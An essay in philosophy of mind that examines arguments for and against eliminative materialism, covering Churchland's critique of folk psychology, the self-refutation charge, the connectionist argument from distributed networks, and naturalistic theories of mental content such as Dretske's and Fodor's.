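Churchland began with what folk psychology fails to explain. It explains almost nothing about mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, or sleep, which takes up a third of our lives. Nor does it explain how a fielder catches a ball on the run, how we see depth from flat images on our retinas, or how memory finds what is relevant so quickly. Churchland thought learning was an especially serious problem. Folk psychology treats learning as storing and manipulating propositional attitudes, but we have to learn how to do this too, and infants and animals learn without language. He concluded from these failures only that folk psychology is superficial at best and might well be false.

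In *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, Horgan and Woodward (1985) replied that we often can't know in advance what a theory should explain. Eighteenth-century chemists tried to explain why metals are shiny by the same factors that explained how metals form compounds. Lavoisier's theory dealt only with compounds, and critics objected that it left out the shininess. Similarly, a theory of why people act as they do may have no bearing on sleep or catching balls. Horgan and Woodward added that psychologists have developed detailed theories of vision, memory and learning using concepts much like belief and desire.

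This reply is convincing about sleep but less so about learning, since learning is one of the main ways people acquire beliefs. Still, Churchland's argument shows at most that some learning does not consist in storing beliefs, and a realist about belief can accept that.

Churchland also argued from folk psychology's history, which he thought was one of retreat and stagnation. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, and they have restricted such explanations, taken literally, to the higher animals only in the last two or three thousand years. He thought we were hardly better than Sophocles at explaining even human behaviour. He called folk psychology a stagnant or degenerating research programme, using the terms of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos.

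Horgan and Woodward doubted that folk psychology has stagnated. They conjectured that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries explained behaviour mainly by lasting character traits, whereas those in the twentieth century often appealed to the situation. People had also become more willing to cite unconscious beliefs and motives. In cognitive psychology, theories that use states like beliefs and desires had led to surprising predictions, which experiments confirmed.

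They also argued that a theory can stay the same for centuries without being false. People still judge that a rock broke a pot, or that a camel died of thirst, using ideas about causes that have barely changed in a thousand years. Someone explaining a friend's behaviour, like a detective or a historian, uses causal generalisations rather than looking for new ones. Churchland himself allowed that a perfect theory might not need to change. Stagnation therefore counts against folk psychology only if the theory has serious faults that people should have corrected by now. His main evidence for such faults was the list of things that folk psychology does not explain, so stagnation adds little to that evidence.

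Churchland thought folk psychology's greatest weakness was its poor fit with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience together provide a connected account of human beings, which already explains much about the senses and the control of movement. Beliefs and desires have no place in this account, and Churchland saw little prospect of reducing them to anything in it. He compared folk psychology's position to that of alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

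Horgan and Woodward agreed that a smooth reduction is unlikely. If Martians with a very different chemistry could have beliefs, no physical kind of any interest to science would include both their beliefs and ours. But beliefs could still exist, because each one could be a particular event in the brain, as Davidson holds, even if no laws connect kinds of belief with kinds of brain event. They found it very odd that Churchland never mentioned this well-known view. They are right that beliefs could exist without a smooth reduction, although the possibility that Davidson is right does not show that they do.

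### Saving alchemy

Functionalists also deny that folk psychology has to reduce to neuroscience. They define mental states by their causal relations to perception, behaviour and each other, regardless of what the states are made of. Brains and computers could then share an organisation that a theory about neurons would not describe. Churchland replied that someone could have defended alchemy in the same way.

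In one version of alchemy, four spirits (mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac) give substances their characteristic properties. Mercury, for example, makes metals shiny and able to melt. Lavoisier and Dalton's chemistry replaced this theory completely. But suppose a defender of alchemy had said that being "ensouled by mercury" is really a functional state, which a substance is in if it tends to reflect light, melt when heated, and combine with other matter in the same state. Substances with very different atomic structures could all be in this state, so on this defence atomic chemistry could not replace alchemy. The defender could add that alchemists knew how to make gold, provided that "gold" means anything with roughly the right outward properties.

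This defence is bad because people could have defended phlogiston or the four humours in the same way. Churchland concluded that we can't save a theory just by calling it abstract. He allowed that the correct theory of cognition might be functional, but thought it would resemble folk psychology about as much as modern chemistry resembles alchemy.

The parody works against anyone who thinks folk psychology is safe because it describes an abstract organisation, but it does not show that folk psychology is as bad a theory as alchemy. Churchland says that what success the alchemists had came mostly from practical skills they learned as apprentices, and that their theory followed their practice more than it guided it. The comparison would be much stronger if talk of beliefs and desires also contributed little to our predictions.

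The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a further argument from the record of other folk theories. Folk physics, folk biology and folk epidemiology all turned out to be radically mistaken. The mind is more complex than any of their subjects, so it would be surprising if folk psychology were right. Churchland's 1981 paper gives several examples of mistaken common-sense views, such as the belief that a moving object soon comes to rest if no force acts on it, but uses them mainly to show that common sense contains theories.

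This argument's sample is one-sided, because it leaves out judgments about broken pots and dead camels, which also rely on folk theories. Folk psychology may also differ in a relevant way from the folk theories that failed. In *The Folklore of the Mind*, Bogdan (1991) says that scientific astronomy marginalised folk astronomy mainly because it works so much better, and visibly so, and asks why the same has not happened to common-sense psychology. An eliminativist can answer that there is no better theory yet. But we also test folk psychology on each other all day and suffer when we get it wrong, whereas a shepherd could think that the sun went round the earth without suffering for it.

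### Predictive success

Several philosophers, including Jerry Fodor in *Psychosemantics* (1987), argued that the success of folk psychology is evidence that it is true. Suppose a friend writes in March that she will be at the north entrance of the station at noon on 6 June, and she is there. We can predict this easily by assuming that she intends to do what she wrote and will remember it, but no one could in practice have predicted it from the state of her neurons. The best explanation for such successes, these philosophers argued, is that folk psychology is roughly true.

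Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that a theory can seem successful even if it completely misrepresents the world. Believers in phlogiston and vital spirits also thought their theories were successful. People overlook failures and explain away anomalies, and may not see how badly a familiar theory is doing until they have an alternative. This is a fair warning about vague explanations, but it seems less persuasive against predictions that specify a time and place three months ahead.

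Something in the friend must have kept track of the time and place for three months and then affected where she went, but she need not have had a separate inner state for each belief we would ascribe to her. So predictive success is stronger evidence that beliefs exist if we assume less about what beliefs have to be.

Terence Horgan and George Graham, and Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, argue that folk psychology describes how people's beliefs and desires depend on their situation and affect what they do, but assumes hardly anything about how the brain produces these patterns. Patricia Churchland had argued that neuroscientists are unlikely to find anything in the brain with the sentence-like structure that beliefs seem to have. Dennett objected to arguments of this kind that folk psychology could be true even if Fodor was wrong about sentence-like structures in the head. Horgan and Woodward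 accept that folk psychology could turn out to be incompatible with science, for example if a radical form of B. F. Skinner's behaviourism were correct, but they see no good reason to expect this.

An eliminativist might object that the imaginary alchemist saved his theory in the same way, by weakening its claims until something satisfied them. But the alchemist gave alchemists' claims a new meaning, whereas Horgan and Graham say that ordinary people never meant anything stronger by theirs. Whether that is true depends on what people mean by "believe", which we cannot find out by studying the brain alone.

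### From a false theory to no beliefs

Even if folk psychology is radically false, replacing it might be a conservative change in Savitt's sense, one that keeps beliefs. Churchland's own examples of mistaken common-sense views include some that were replaced conservatively and some that were not. Physicists no longer think that weight is intrinsic to a body, but they still think that bodies have weight. By contrast, they no longer think that there is a celestial sphere. Eliminativists therefore need a reason to think that belief is more like the sphere than like weight.

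Horgan and Woodward separate the general principles of folk psychology from the claim that people have the states these principles mention. If nobody feared anything, the principle that anyone who fears that p wants p not to be the case would have no counterexamples, so on the usual logical reading it would be true. The principle could also be wrong about people who are afraid, since someone may fear a rollercoaster ride and still want it. So finding mistakes in the principles about fear is not enough to show that there are no fears.

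Stich's later doubt about how much mismatch is too much also bears on this premise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey points out that this doubt would be a problem for both realists about belief and eliminativists. He also objects that philosophers disagree about what makes something a cause or a person, yet we do not give up those distinctions. A distinction can be worth keeping even if it does not settle every case, but if belief is one of the unsettled cases, the argument does not establish that there are no beliefs.

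### Whether eliminativism refutes itself

Many philosophers have thought that they could reject eliminativism without looking at any of this evidence. C. D. Broad argued as early as 1925 that such a view contradicts itself, because it implies that people misjudge what their minds are like, and a misjudgment is itself a mental state. Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, sets out a simple form of the charge:

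1. The eliminativist sincerely says, "There are no beliefs."
2. So she believes that there are no beliefs.
3. So there is at least one belief, and her view is incoherent.

The alleged contradiction is between the sentence "There are no beliefs" and the act of asserting it. The sentence itself is consistent, and would have been true before there was any life. Churchland discusses a similar argument, according to which, if there are no beliefs or intentions, the eliminativist's words do not express any and so are meaningless noise.

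Patricia Churchland replied with an analogy, which Paul Churchland used in his 1981 paper. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differ from dead ones by having a vital spirit. Someone could have argued that denying vital spirit is self-refuting, since a speaker without it would be dead, and a dead person's words would mean nothing. This argument assumes that life requires vital spirit, which the speaker denies. The charge that eliminativism is self-refuting likewise assumes that sincere or meaningful speech requires belief. An eliminativist rejects that assumption and expects a better theory to explain speech without appealing to belief.

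Devitt agrees that the charge begs the question, since talking is different from holding the folk theory of talking. But he thinks eliminativists still need to provide a very strong argument against folk psychology and another way to describe and explain what people say and do. In his view, none of them has come close to providing either, and the evidence strongly favours realism, though not conclusively. So the lack of an alternative makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent. This seems right, since no one in the seventeenth century could explain life in any detail without appealing to vital spirit, even though vital spirit did not exist.

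Paul Boghossian gave a more sophisticated version of the charge in "The Status of Content" (1990). He argued that anyone who denies that thoughts have content must also deny that sentences do. On his view, to have content is mainly to have a truth condition, a way the world must be for the thought or sentence to be true. He then considered an eliminativist who says that all sentences ascribing content, such as "'Es regnet' is true if and only if it is raining", are false. She implies that these sentences have truth conditions which the world fails to meet, and so contradicts her own claim that no sentence has a truth condition.

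The eliminativist might say instead that these sentences do not state facts, as some philosophers say that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval and does not describe anything. Boghossian replied that we can say this only if we treat truth as a real property that some sentences can have and others cannot. The eliminativist denies that there is such a property, so Boghossian concluded that her position is incoherent, not just implausible.

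Devitt answered by distinguishing two notions of truth. Robust truth is a property that helps to explain how language and thought work, and this is what the eliminativist rejects. Deflationary truth is only a convenient device for agreeing with claims. For example, someone who can't remember what Goldbach's conjecture is can still endorse it by calling it true. To call a sentence false in this sense is just to deny it. So the eliminativist can say without contradiction that every sentence ascribing a robust truth condition is false in the deflationary sense, which means only that no sentence has a robust truth condition.

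Devitt and Rey (1991) report in *Transcending Transcendentalism* that Boghossian conceded this point but raised another. He argued that the eliminativist must also accept that the phrase "has a robust truth condition" refers to no real property, and that sentences containing it have no robust truth conditions. Boghossian thought that these claims presuppose robust truth and therefore contradict each other. Devitt had agreed in passing in 1990, but he and Rey withdrew that concession. They pointed out that atheists can deny that anything is divine without supposing that "divine" refers to a property. Likewise, they argued, the eliminativist can use the term "robust truth" to say that nothing has it. Barrio (1996), in *Trascendentalismo, contenido semático y verdad*, also argues that Boghossian's argument is invalid.

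An eliminativist could give up the word "true" altogether and describe the sentences she rejects as, for example, disconfirmed. Boghossian objected that every declarative sentence must at least have a deflationary truth condition. Devitt and Rey replied that his objection assumes a satisfactory notion of deflationary truth, and this eliminativist denies that there is one. But they agreed with him that her position is very implausible.

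Boghossian's argument shows that eliminativists need an account of language without robust truth conditions, as well as an account of thought without beliefs, but it does not show that eliminativism is incoherent. Devitt assumes that eliminativists can go on using words such as "theory" and "reject", but admits that they would have to replace any that turned out to involve content. This matters for Churchland's argument because he gives evidence that a theory is false, and we usually explain what evidence is by saying what it gives people reason to believe. He would need to explain it in some other way.

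Churchland's paper sketches a possible replacement for folk psychology, in which neuroscientists discover complex brain states and represent them as solids in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence that someone would confidently accept is then a one-dimensional projection of one of these solids, much as a shadow is a flat projection of a body. The sentence carries information about the speaker's state but leaves out most of its structure, and on this theory she can assert it without having any belief. Churchland admitted that this was speculation without "actual substance", meant to help readers imagine giving up folk psychology. In 1981 he could not point to any theory that explained thought and speech in this way.

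## The argument from how networks store information

When Churchland attacked folk psychology in 1981, the leading theories of cognition seemed to support the existence of beliefs, because they treated thinking as the manipulation of inner symbols, much as a computer manipulates strings of characters. Jerry Fodor had defended a strong version of this idea, the language of thought hypothesis, in 1975. Crane, in *The Language of Thought*, describes it as the view that anyone who believes, wants or hopes something has a sentence with that content written in her head in a mental language. Supporters mean this literally, and hold that the belief that the dog chased the cat contains the same mental words as the belief that the cat chased the dog, in a different arrangement.

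A computer's operations depend only on the form of its symbols (their syntax), not on what the symbols are about. If thinking works like this, a belief causes behaviour through its form, and its content accompanies the form but has no effect of its own. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich argued that psychologists should sort mental states by form alone, because a state's content depends on too many things besides the state itself.

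### Mrs. T's belief

The book's chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* describes Mrs. T, whom Stich's family employed when he was a child. President McKinley's assassination in 1901 had deeply shocked her as a young woman. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Some weeks before her death, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she still answered "McKinley was assassinated." But she could not say whether he was alive or dead, whether assassinated people die, or whether she had died herself. Nearly everyone Stich consulted thought she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

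Stich supposed, for the sake of argument, that the disease had erased her other beliefs and left the mental sentence about McKinley untouched. That sentence would keep all its causal powers, and if someone could restore the lost beliefs, it would combine with them just as before. A psychologist who sorts states by form can say that she was in the same state all along, with fewer and fewer beliefs for it to interact with, whereas one who sorts by content has to say that the state stopped being the belief that McKinley was assassinated, even though the mental sentence itself had not changed.

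Stich described two cases in which people use the same words but may not share a belief. His son could say at the age of eight that E = mc², but Stich was strongly inclined to think that the belief behind these words was radically different from a physicist's. He also imagined future scientists who have very different views about hydrogen and say that the Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. When he asked whether these scientists share our belief, people tended to feel that they both do and don't.

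Stich's explanation, in the chapter *A Content Theory of Belief*, is that we describe other people's beliefs by comparing them with our own. To say that someone believes that p is, roughly, to say that she is in a state like the one that would normally lead the speaker to assert "p". Whether the description is right therefore depends partly on who gives it. A physicist and a classmate could disagree about whether the boy believes that E = mc² without either being wrong about him. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich adds that people ascribe the same content to states of Einstein, someone with brain damage and a dog, though these states may differ dramatically.

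Sorting mental states by form makes some regularities hard to state. Suppose one woman hears a forecast, another looks at the sky, and both take umbrellas. If their mental sentences differ in form, a psychologist who describes mental states only by their syntax has no simple way to say that people who expect rain tend to take umbrellas. Critics of Stich objected that content-based theories easily explain many regularities of this kind.

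Even if Stich was right about psychology, his argument supports kind dissolution rather than elimination. The example of Mrs. T works only if she once believed that McKinley was assassinated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the states he wanted psychologists to study are still much like beliefs. In 1983, Stich left it open whether the word "belief" refers to anything.

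Stich later retreated even from the claim about psychology. In *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he wrote that the jury was "still out" on whether a successful science could use categories based on content. In his replies to critics, he conceded that several flourishing branches of psychology seem to use them, including research on biased judgment and on how children come to understand minds. He had assumed, "rather naïvely", that all serious psychology would gradually become computational. He was still puzzled by how these sciences manage with such vague categories. He also came to doubt that a few philosophers' intuitions about cases like Mrs. T show how most people ascribe beliefs.

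### Propositional modularity

To show that there are no beliefs, an eliminativist needs to identify a requirement for beliefs that nothing in our heads meets. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) proposed one, propositional modularity, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They held that folk psychology takes beliefs to be "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable" states that help to cause other such states and, in the end, behaviour. That is, each belief exists separately from the others, has content, and can play its own causal role.

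Beliefs can be separate in this sense and still depend on each other. Nobody could believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars and refrigerators. But once Henry has this background, he might wake from a nap having forgotten only where the keys are.

The requirement of a separate causal role is easiest to see when someone has two reasons for doing the same thing. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. She believes she can do either at her office, and she goes there. According to Ramsey and colleagues, it is possible in folk psychology that she went only because she wanted to see her assistant, even though she would have gone for the e-mail if he had been away. Davidson had long before raised the problem of what makes one of two such reasons the one a person acts on.

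Many psychological models of memory fit this picture. In the kind of semantic network that Collins and Quillian developed, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one proposition's node without changing the rest of the network, and can check whether a particular search activated the node for, say, the proposition that cats have paws.

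### Two small networks

Connectionist models are networks of simple units, each with a numerical level of activation. A connection between two units has a weight, which determines how strongly one affects the other. If the input units have activations x₁, x₂, … and w₁, w₂, … are the weights of their connections to some further unit, that unit's activation depends on the total

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

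where b is a number called the unit's bias. "Hidden" units lie between the input and the output. Modellers usually regard what a network knows as stored in its weights and biases.

Ramsey and colleagues restricted their argument to connectionist models that meet three conditions. The model must spread its information across the weights and biases, so that no one can say which part of it represents a given proposition. Its individual hidden units must not stand for anything easily recognisable. Its designers must offer it as a theory of cognition that competes with other psychological theories, rather than as an account of how some other theory is implemented.

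Their own example, Network A, had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each proposition as a string of 16 digits, eight for an animal and eight for a feature. "Dogs have fur", for example, was 11000011 00001111. An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". The training set contained ten true propositions and six false ones:

| Animal | True: the animal has… | False: the animal has… |
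|---|---|---|
| Dogs | fur, paws, fleas, legs | scales, fins |
| Cats | fur, paws, fleas | gills, fins |
| Fish | scales, fins, gills | legs, fleas |

They trained the network by backpropagation, a method that compares the output with the correct answer and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error. They stopped when the output was consistently above 0.9 for the true propositions and below 0.1 for the false ones. The network also gave correct outputs for some propositions outside the training set, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

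Network A thus contains the information that dogs have fur, but no part of it corresponds to that proposition the way a node does in a semantic network. Many weights and biases affect every answer, and each carries information about many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur helped cause a particular answer.

They then trained Network B in the same way, with "Fish have eggs" as a seventeenth proposition. The two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the new proposition. But two networks trained on the same propositions will usually end up with different weights if their initial weights differ, so the widespread differences between A and B may not result from the added proposition.

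The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A belief is a separate state with content, which can be causally active on one occasion and inert on another.
2. Nothing in networks like A and B is such a state.
3. So if networks of this kind give the best account of human belief and memory, nothing in us is a belief.

The conclusion is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether human memory is like this. They pointed out that someone who is sure that people have beliefs can use the same conditional to argue that human memory is not like this. But they did give eliminativism at least a sketch of a psychological theory without propositional attitudes, which it had lacked. Some critics had claimed that such a theory was almost unimaginable.

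Ramsey and colleagues also argued that networks containing the information that dogs have fur share no other feature that connectionist theory can describe. To a connectionist they are a "chaotically disjunctive set", whereas in folk psychology people who believe that dogs have fur form a natural kind. This argument is weaker than the one about causal roles. It resembles Stich's case from 1983, and shows at most that "believes that dogs have fur" is a poor scientific category. Denying that there are beliefs requires the claim that nothing in the network is separate enough to be one.

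These networks are now obsolete as models of memory, and even in 1990 Ramsey and colleagues called them "tiny toys". Some critics doubted that anyone could train such a network on a few thousand propositions, let alone a few hundred thousand. The language models of the 2020s, which are also networks trained by back propagation, have removed that doubt, though their success does not show that human memory works the same way. Another criticism was that Henry can learn where the keys are by being told, whereas a network would need extensive retraining to store one more fact. Ramsey and colleagues replied that faults in the models do not undermine their claim, which is a conditional, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. That is correct, but if no such model could describe human memory, the conditional gives us no reason to doubt that we have beliefs.

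### Looking for hidden beliefs

A word processor may store parts of a sentence at scattered places in a computer's memory. No one could find the sentence just by looking, but someone who knew the system could delete it without affecting other sentences. Perhaps networks also store propositions separately in some way that is hard to see. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule this out and that finding such storage would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that it was likely.

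In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Forster and Saidel take the argument to assume that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. They present a concrete network as a counterexample. Defenders of the original argument replied that the parts of this network that act separately are not truly distributed.

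Network B comes close to being a counterexample. The code for "eggs" is 11001000, and the codes for all the other features begin with 00. So for the other sixteen propositions, the input units for the first two feature digits are always at 0 and add nothing to any hidden unit's total. One could therefore add "Fish have eggs" to Network A by hand, by adjusting the four connections from one of these input units until the hidden units responded just as they do to "Fish have gills". The answers to the original sixteen propositions would not change. This shows that widespread differences between two networks don't rule out a small, separate change that would have added the proposition. It doesn't show that distributed networks in general store propositions separately, because it relies on an accident of the coding and the adjustment would also affect "Dogs have eggs". Researchers have since looked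 for separately stored facts inside language models too.

Andy Clark suggested that we can identify the causes of an action without finding any separate parts. On his proposal, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur.

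In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replied with an example from the 1990 paper. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train no longer runs, and infers that the butler is lying. Suppose only the belief about the train played a role in this inference. Without it, Clouseau might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

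This is a well-known difficulty for tests of this kind, not only those about beliefs. If a child breaks a window with a stone just before a friend would have done so, the window would have broken even without the first stone, but we can still find out who broke it by following the stones. If Clouseau's memory is like Network A, there seems to be nothing comparable to follow.

Several critics proposed that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation in the hidden units when the network receives that proposition as input. In Network A this pattern was (21, 75, 73, 12). Ramsey and colleagues objected that a pattern lasts only as long as the input and that a network can have only one at a time, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with countless other things they rarely think about. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that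 a belief is a lasting disposition to produce such a pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions cannot be separated, so we cannot say that one was active in an inference while another was inert.

The two proposals seem stronger together. A belief could be a lasting disposition that is active on a given occasion if the corresponding pattern occurs on the way to the conclusion. Clouseau's belief about the train would be the active one if a pattern for the train occurred as he was thinking and a pattern for the hotel did not. Network A cannot work this way, because it goes from input to output in a single pass, but a network that passes through a series of states might. Folk psychology also allows for beliefs that affect someone's reasoning without ever coming to mind, and the combined proposal would not cover those.

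### Levels of description

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the language of thought against connectionism in 1988. A network might be the machinery on which a language of thought runs, much as transistors are the machinery on which a word processor runs. We wouldn't find the word processor's sentences by examining its transistors, because the sentences belong to a more abstract level of description. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that we need a language of thought to explain why people who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. We should expect this if mental sentences have parts that can change places. A network with no such parts might be able to represent one of these thoughts and not the other.

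This is a reason to doubt that models like Network A describe human cognition, but it doesn't refute the conditional. Ramsey and colleagues had limited their claim to networks that compete with symbolic theories at the psychological level, and they expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome it. Anyone who appeals to a higher level of description also has to show that the brain, described at that level, does contain separate states with content, not just that such a level could exist.

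Ramsey later argued that the 1990 paper had not gone far enough. In a 2007 book, he held that networks like these contain no inner representations at all. If so, nothing in them has content, and the question of whether their beliefs are separate does not arise.

### Whether beliefs need separate parts

Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, calls this the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism. Much of the debate concerns its first premise. Dennett and John Heil replied that folk psychology requires far less separate inner structure than Ramsey and colleagues supposed. If Dennett and Heil are right, someone whose memory worked like Network A would still believe that dogs have fur, provided she said so, acted accordingly and drew the right conclusions.

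Examples like Alice's are the best evidence against this reply. People ask which of two reasons someone acted on, and juries sometimes have to decide. They usually assume there is an answer even if the person herself doesn't know it. But this assumption is about what happened on a particular occasion. If Alice went because she wanted to see her assistant, something must have happened differently than if she had gone for the e-mail. It does not follow that she had stored the two desires in separate places, or that a modeller could have removed one without disturbing the other. The case for separate causal roles is therefore better than the case for separate storage, which is what the networks count most clearly against.

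### Stich's change of mind

Even if folk psychology requires separate states and we have none, one could say that we have beliefs but were wrong about what they are like. Ramsey and colleagues saw this, and admitted that whether a theory change is radical is "a judgment call". Lycan was willing to give up large parts of the common-sense theory of belief. He expected the word "belief" to refer to some inner state that carries information, perhaps with only a few of the properties that people ascribe to beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues objected that on such a liberal view phlogiston exists too, since one could say that it is oxygen and early chemists were very wrong about it.

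In 1991, Stich withdrew this objection. He now thought that the step from "folk psychology says many false things about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs" requires a theory of reference, an account of how words are connected to things. According to a simple description theory, a word refers to whatever fits almost everything that people say about it. This makes the step easy, but the same reasoning would show that nothing in current science exists, because every theory probably contains some mistakes. Lycan preferred a causal-historical theory, on which a word refers to whatever people first used it to name, and later speakers inherit this reference. On that theory, it is hard to see how mistakes about beliefs, however serious, could show that there are none.

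Philosophers usually choose between these theories by consulting their intuitions. For example, suppose that the story of Jonah grew out of tall tales about an ordinary man, and that someone else, by coincidence, really did spend three days inside a great fish. The name "Jonah" seems to refer to the ordinary man, which supports the causal-historical theory. Stich concluded that a theory of reference belongs to psychology, because it describes the unspoken theory behind such intuitions. That unspoken theory may not settle unusual cases. He suggested an experiment in which people take a theory they accept, imagine scientists replacing its claims one after another, and ask at each step whether its central term still refers to anything. In his experience, most people no longer have clear intuitions once they imagine that the theory is seriously mistaken. So if folk psychology is as bad as eliminativists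 say, the claim that there are no beliefs may be neither true nor false. Stich acknowledged that he did not have the data to defend this properly.

He added that even a definite answer would hardly matter, because our intuitions select only one of many possible ways of connecting words to things, and on some of the others "believes" would apply to plenty of people. This argument seems to prove too much, since it also implies that it would hardly matter whether demons exist. That question mattered a good deal to people whose neighbours thought they were possessed.

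Ramsey did not follow his former co-author. He replied that we can reject demons without an agreed theory of reference, but this does not settle what to say about someone with a memory like Network A. If asked, she would say that dogs have fur, and she would correctly conclude that cats have legs, though no separate part of her would be the belief that dogs have fur. Her condition is much closer to having a belief than schizophrenia is to having a demon. Someone could know everything about how her memory works and still be unsure whether to call it belief.

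## Whether aboutness can be explained in natural terms

An eliminativist can accept that people have inner states that cause their behaviour and still deny that any of them is about anything. Quine's argument suggested this view, since he thought that no physical fact settles whether a speaker means rabbits or stages in the lives of rabbits. Churchland's complaint that beliefs have no place in natural scientists' account of human beings suggested it too.

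A natural account of content would answer both of them by explaining what makes an inner state about rain, in terms a biologist or physicist could accept. It would provide the facts Quine thought were missing and give content a place in science. The account alone would not prove that there are beliefs, because people's brains would still have to contain states that met its conditions. But it would remove one of the main reasons for thinking that nothing physical could be a belief.

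A natural account of aboutness has to explain why a state is about one thing rather than another and allow the state to be false, without relying on words like "means" or "intends". The simplest proposal, that a state is about whatever causes it, fails because it rules out error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since both cats and small foxes can cause her state, the proposal implies that the state means "cat or small fox", which would make Joan right. Fodor named this the disjunction problem because the content becomes a list joined by "or".

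Philosophers usually test their accounts on the frog. A frog darts out its tongue at a passing fly, but also at a small lead pellet thrown past it. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that some nerve fibres from the frog's eye respond best to small dark objects moving across its view. Let R be the inner state that sets off the tongue. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if R means that there is a fly, but not if R means only that there is something small, dark and moving.

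### Information

Fred Dretske started from the sense in which tree rings carry information about a tree's age. On his definition, a state R indicates a condition C if and only if C obtains and

P(C | R) = 1,

given certain background conditions, such as normal weather in the case of the tree. Nothing can indicate what is not so, which leaves no room for error. In 1986 Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, and we could use the same tube as a pressure gauge. If its function is to indicate temperature, then it is wrong when a change in pressure distorts the reading.

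A thermometer's function depends on the purposes of the people who use it. To explain aboutness in natural terms, Dretske needed functions that do not depend on anyone's purposes. Evolution is the obvious source of such functions in the frog's case, but it is not clear which function it has given R. Suppose, as Fodor did for the sake of argument, that all and only the small dark moving things near the frog's pond are flies. R then indicates both flies and small dark moving things, and it has helped frogs to eat by doing both. Whether the frog is in error when it takes a pellet for food depends on which of these we call R's function.

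Dretske found a similar difficulty in some ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a natural case of error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But their function might equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they are working perfectly.

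Dretske replied that a creature has determinate content only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If it can always add another way, there is no fixed list of nearby signals that its state might be about instead. Frogs seem not to learn what R responds to, so on this proposal R has no determinate content, and the frog cannot be wrong about the pellet. The proposal also seems to exclude innate perception. By 1988 Dretske appeared to have dropped learning as a general requirement, though he kept it for content that explains behaviour.

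Stich has summarised this later theory. Suppose a pigeon gets grain if it pecks when a light is red, and some state of its brain already indicates red light. Conditioning connects this state to pecking because it indicates red light, and this gives the state the function of indicating red light. Dretske counted such a state as a belief, or at least the beginnings of one.

Fodor had objected to an earlier version of the theory, in which a learning period fixes a state's content. Suppose a child learns to recognise dogs and mistakes a fox for one just after her training ends. A fox would have had the same effect just before it ended, so we could equally say that she learned to recognise anything that is either a dog or a fox. Appealing to what her teacher meant her to learn would explain her thoughts by the teacher's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*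 adds that there is no principled way to say when learning is over.

The pigeon is a better example than the child, because whether it gets grain does not depend on what anyone thinks it is learning. But it raises the same problem as the frog. If every light of a certain brightness in the laboratory is red, the pigeon also gets grain for pecking at lights of that brightness. *Indication and adaptation* (Godfrey-Smith, 1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but in a way that points towards a better theory.

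### Asymmetric dependence

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor proposed an account that did without functions and histories, and he refined it in *A Theory of Content* (1990). He began from what he called robustness. A mental symbol can mean "cow" even though other things, such as a horse on a dark night, sometimes cause it (the example is from *Fodor*, a set of Lancaster University course notes).

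His idea was that mistakes depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. Foxes cause a person's "dog" symbol only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, whereas she could learn to tell foxes apart and still apply the symbol to dogs. In general, a symbol "X" means X if

1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. if anything else causes "X"s, its doing so depends on Xs causing them, but not vice versa;
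3. this dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation does not mean food. After training, the bell might still make the dog salivate even if food no longer did.

We can apply these conditions to the frog. If flies came to look different and no longer caused R, pellets would still cause it, so the effect of pellets doesn't depend on the effect of flies. But if small dark moving things no longer caused R, neither flies nor pellets would. So R seems to be about small dark moving things, and the frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake.

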